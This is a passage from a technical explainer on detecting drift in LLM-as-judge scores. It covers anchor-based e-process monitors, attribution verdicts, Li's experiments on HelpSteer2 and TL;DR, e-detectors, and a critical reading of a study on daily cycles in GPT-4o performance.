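The bet λ depends only on earlier anchors. It is roughly the average past difference from the baseline divided by the average squared difference, so it is larger when the differences are consistent than when they are noisy. An upper limit on λ keeps e from becoming negative. If the judge and the human labels agree on average, g₀ is 0.5 and the limit is 2.

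The evidence for each rubric and direction is the product of its e-values. With R rubrics there are 2R products, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches 2R/α. Each product has at most an α/(2R) chance of ever reaching this threshold by accident, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α.

A guard window of W cases determines the verdict:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
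- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or no more than W cases afterwards, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor doesn't within W cases, the verdict is "system".

The rule gives priority to the judge because the main monitor relies on the judge's scores. A "judge" verdict therefore doesn't rule out that the product has also become worse. A "system" verdict could mean that a chatbot's replies have become worse or that users have begun to ask harder questions within a topic, which would be a change in the case mix under the accounting identity.

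### How many anchors a small shift needs

Suppose there are five rubrics and α is 0.1, so the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. Suppose also that a new version of the judge scores every anchor exactly 0.072 higher on one rubric. This was the largest average shift in Li's version change on the first of two datasets.

1. Rescaling halves the shift to 0.036.
2. With a bet of 2, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + 2 × 0.036 = 1.072.
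3. The evidence passes 100 after 67 anchors, because 1.072⁶⁷ is about 105.
4. With one anchor after every fifth case, that takes 335 cases.

In practice, the gap varies from anchor to anchor. Suppose it is above its average by 0.25, or one step on a five-point scale, for half the anchors and below by the same amount for the other half. The multipliers are then 1.322 and 0.822. Their average is still 1.072, but the evidence grows by multiplication, so two anchors, one from each half, multiply it by 1.087 instead of 1.072² = 1.149. The evidence now takes about 111 anchors to reach 100. Li's median delay for this version change was 498 cases, or about 100 anchors.

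For small shifts in noisy scores, the number of anchors needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. If the judge became more lenient by 0.072 on only one of six equally common topics, the average shift across the anchors would be 0.012. With the same noise, the test would need about 4,000 anchors even with the best bet.

Li's method compares every gap between the judge's score and the human label with one overall baseline, so anchors on which the two have always disagreed add noise. A team could reduce this noise by comparing each new score with the old judge's average score on the same anchor. The team could then detect a change without human labels, but would still need them to see whether the new judge is more accurate.

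### A changed version and three detectors

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot replies scored on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 cases, and any change came after the 300th. Each main experiment used 60 streams. For the version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge.

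With 200 anchors, one after every fifth case, the anchor monitor detected the version change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors, one after every twentieth case, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Only 900 cases followed the change, so the judge re-scored just 45 anchors, fewer than the 67 needed for detection in the worked example, even without noise.

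Li also ran a rolling z-test and a Page-Hinkley detector on the same anchor scores. Each cell below gives the results for HelpSteer2 first, then TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms in drift-free streams | Version change detected | Median delay for the version change (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at 5% | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 130, 168 |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 555, 550 |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 498, 555 |

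The rolling z-test was fast, but its alarms meant little because it also raised them on most streams without a change. This table probably counts only alarms that came after the change, which would explain why it gives 97% for the e-process rather than the 60 of 60 runs reported above. On HelpSteer2, the z-test raised 16 of its 60 alarms before the change, and the other 44 make up the 73% in the table. By the same reasoning, two of the e-process's 60 detections were probably false alarms raised before the change.

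Page-Hinkley's poor result is weaker evidence against running totals in general, because its power also depends on the allowance, and another setting might have detected the small shift more often. Li set its threshold using 60 separate drift-free streams, which the e-process did not need.

### A stricter prompt and too few anchors

The version change was an easy test of attribution. The main monitor detects only falling scores, and the new judge was slightly more lenient on most rubrics, so the change was unlikely to cause a false "system" verdict. Li acknowledges that this design partly explains why there were no such verdicts.

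A stricter judge is a harder test because its lower scores can be mistaken for a decline in the product. Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. In a synthetic version, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. The table shows how often the verdict was wrongly "system" in 120 runs, half of which also included a decline in the product.

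| Change in the judge | Anchor frequency | Guard window (cases) | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 in 5 | 50 | 0 | 6 |
| Synthetic | 1 in 20 | 50 | 98 | 112 |
| Stricter prompt | 1 in 5 | 50 | 29 | 5 |
| Stricter prompt | 1 in 5 | 150 | 18 | 1 |
| Stricter prompt | 1 in 5 | 300 | 10 | 0 |

When anchors were rare, the method usually attributed a change in the judge to the product, because the main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchor monitor had enough evidence. On HelpSteer2, the anchor monitor's median delay was 120 cases with frequent anchors and 420 with rare ones. Those delays correspond to 24 and 21 anchors, so the frequency of the anchors mattered much more than the size of the anchor set (200 or 50).

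A team that improves only its main monitor can therefore get more wrong verdicts. When the strong judge scores more of the incoming cases, the main monitor reacts faster to a changed judge as well as to a worse product. In a smaller experiment on HelpSteer2, with 30 streams, the stricter prompt and one anchor in five, raising the sampling rate from 10% to 30% increased wrong "system" verdicts from 7% to 33% of runs. The team has to add anchors at the same time or widen the guard window. Widening the window adds only slightly to the cost of judge calls but delays every "system" verdict.

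The stricter prompt is a revision of the guideline under the definition of label drift used here. The anchor monitor would raise the same alarm for a revised prompt as for a changed model. A team that records its own prompts can tell the two apart, unless the provider has altered hidden instructions.

### What the verdict assumes

The study is a preprint by a single author, Li. Li built every stream by resampling about 1,500 existing items per dataset, using stored scores that the judges had given once. The 60 runs therefore test the method on different samples of cases, not on 60 different judge changes. For the "silent" version change, Li substituted a model from a cheaper line, which may not resemble an unannounced update.

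Stored scores also make the baseline exact. A live judge gives somewhat different scores each time, so its baseline contains error. If the original judge scored 200 anchors once each, with random errors of standard deviation 0.25, its average would typically be off by about 0.018. The monitor would treat this error as a small permanent shift. With similar noise in later scores, the evidence would reach 100 after roughly 1,850 anchors, even though the judge had not changed. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would postpone such false alarms, as would betting only on shifts larger than some tolerance. Li's main monitor does the latter, with a margin of 0.05.

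In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) proved that the average run length of a monitor with an estimated baseline reaches the intended level as the baseline sample grows. In their experiments, as few as 30 observations were enough. But the proof holds the intended run length fixed while the sample grows, so a team that wants a much longer run without false alarms may need a larger baseline.

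The human labels must also remain a valid reference. If people's understanding of "helpful" changes, the anchor monitor will still detect changes in the judge relative to the old labels, but those labels may no longer reflect what the team wants. Li recommends re-labelling the anchors periodically. Re-labelling would add the annotators' drift to the baseline, so the team would have to measure that drift with the methods for human annotators.

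The anchor monitor tests only whether the average gap has changed. It can detect a change of origin, in Zhang and Yang's terms, but not a change of order or resolution that leaves the average the same. In Li's data on verbosity in HelpSteer2, the two versions differed by only 0.072 on average, but they gave the same score to just 63% of replies, and their scores had a correlation of 0.46. Some of that disagreement may be random variation between runs, which Li did not measure.

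Anchors also have to cover the kinds of case that the judge now scores. If a new version of the judge became stricter only about photographs, and the anchors were chosen before the judge received any, the anchor monitor would detect no change. The main monitor would detect the lower scores, and the verdict would wrongly be "system".

### A judge that stays the same for a long time

In Li's streams, the judge changed after only 60 anchors. A hosted model may stay the same for months, which makes a later change harder to detect with a single e-process. If the bet depends on the average of all past differences, a long period without a change keeps the bet small when the judge does change. After 2,000 anchors without a change, detecting the 0.072 shift with the noise in the earlier example would take more than 500 anchors instead of just over 100.

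Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every observation and combining them, a method they call an e-detector. One version resembles CUSUM:

Mₙ = eₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

If the accumulated evidence has fallen below 1, the next multiplication starts from 1, so later evidence doesn't have to make up for losses during a quiet period. The team also needs to calculate its bets from recent anchors, because resetting the evidence would not enlarge a bet that depends on the whole history.

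This comes with a weaker guarantee. A threshold of 1,000 ensures at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm, but it no longer limits the chance of ever having one. This is usually acceptable for a service that runs for years, since the team can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar detector to find changes that nobody had specified in advance. Their monitor repeatedly learns which features distinguish recent texts from earlier ones, then bets on those features. They tested it on notes drafted by an AI scribe in a hospital's rheumatology department, before and after a known model update. It detected the change much faster than monitors that tracked a fixed measure. A team could apply it to a judge's written explanations, which might change even if the average score doesn't. Without anchors, it couldn't show whether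 the judge or the cases had changed.

An alarm shows that something has changed but gives a poor estimate of how much. The monitor stops when the evidence is unusually strong, so the data up to that point tend to exaggerate the shift. A team should follow an alarm with a fresh comparison on a fixed number of anchors, chosen as it would be for any single paired test. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists recalibration, human review and suspending the affected feature as possible responses. Xie also warns that guarantees calculated before the change may no longer hold and may need to be rebuilt.

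### Daily and weekly cycles in a fixed model

All these methods assume that an unchanged judge behaves the same on average at any hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested that assumption in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*. They asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics question ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025, and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

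Scores showed no significant long-term trend, but six periodic components explained about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Together, these components could move the average by 0.139 from its lowest point to its highest. Tschisgale and Wulff interpret them as a daily rhythm that varies over the week. Average scores were highest at 9 a.m. German time on Wednesdays and lowest at 3 a.m. on Tuesdays. The researchers suggest that the provider may run the model in cheaper ways when demand is high, but they had no data on server load.

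The evidence for these cycles is weaker than the 20% suggests. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so even without cycles, averages of ten independent answers would have a standard deviation of 0.082. The observed figure was 0.083, which leaves little room for a cycle of that size. The researchers also tested 87 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. About four would be expected to pass by chance, and six passed. The study covers only one model and one physics question, so it can't show whether an AI judge's scores follow a similar pattern.

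If a judge's scores rose and fell in a cycle, the cycle would be a batch effect in the terms used here, and it could seriously distort a drift test. A team that scored its anchors at a high point and again at a low point would find a shift that no version change had caused. Adding more anchors at the same two times would only make the false result look more certain.

For an e-process, the danger depends on how many anchors fall in each part of the cycle. Suppose the judge scores 0.07 above its baseline for 12 hours and 0.07 below it for the next 12. With a constant bet of 2 on leniency and no other noise, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.07 in the high period and 0.93 in the low one. With 20 anchors in each period, the evidence peaks at about 3.9, well short of 100, and then falls to 0.9. With 100 anchors in each, it would pass 800 within the first 12 hours. The rise in the judge's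 scores would be real but temporary, and the team is looking for a lasting change.

A rolling z-test with a window of a few hours would raise alarms at the same times every day. A window of exactly one week would average out daily and weekly cycles, but it would detect real changes more slowly and still need a correction for repeated testing.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend measuring every hour for at least a full week, with at least ten repetitions each time. For a single question, that means 1,680 answers. A team with a varied anchor set can spread its effort over different anchors instead:

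- It should schedule anchors by the clock. Li's schedule of one anchor after every fifth case would put most of them in busy hours. One anchor an hour gives 168 a week, more than the 111 needed in the noisy example.
- It should draw the anchors at random each hour, so that difficult ones don't always fall at the same time of day.
- It should measure the baseline over a whole week too. A baseline from one afternoon would make the judge's ordinary behaviour at night look like a change.
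- After an alarm, it should check whether the shift appears at all hours and persists for another full week before it treats the judge as changed.

If the old version is still available, the team can run both versions on the same anchors in the same hour. This removes any cycle that affects both equally, but the provider may run the two versions on different servers, so their cycles could differ.
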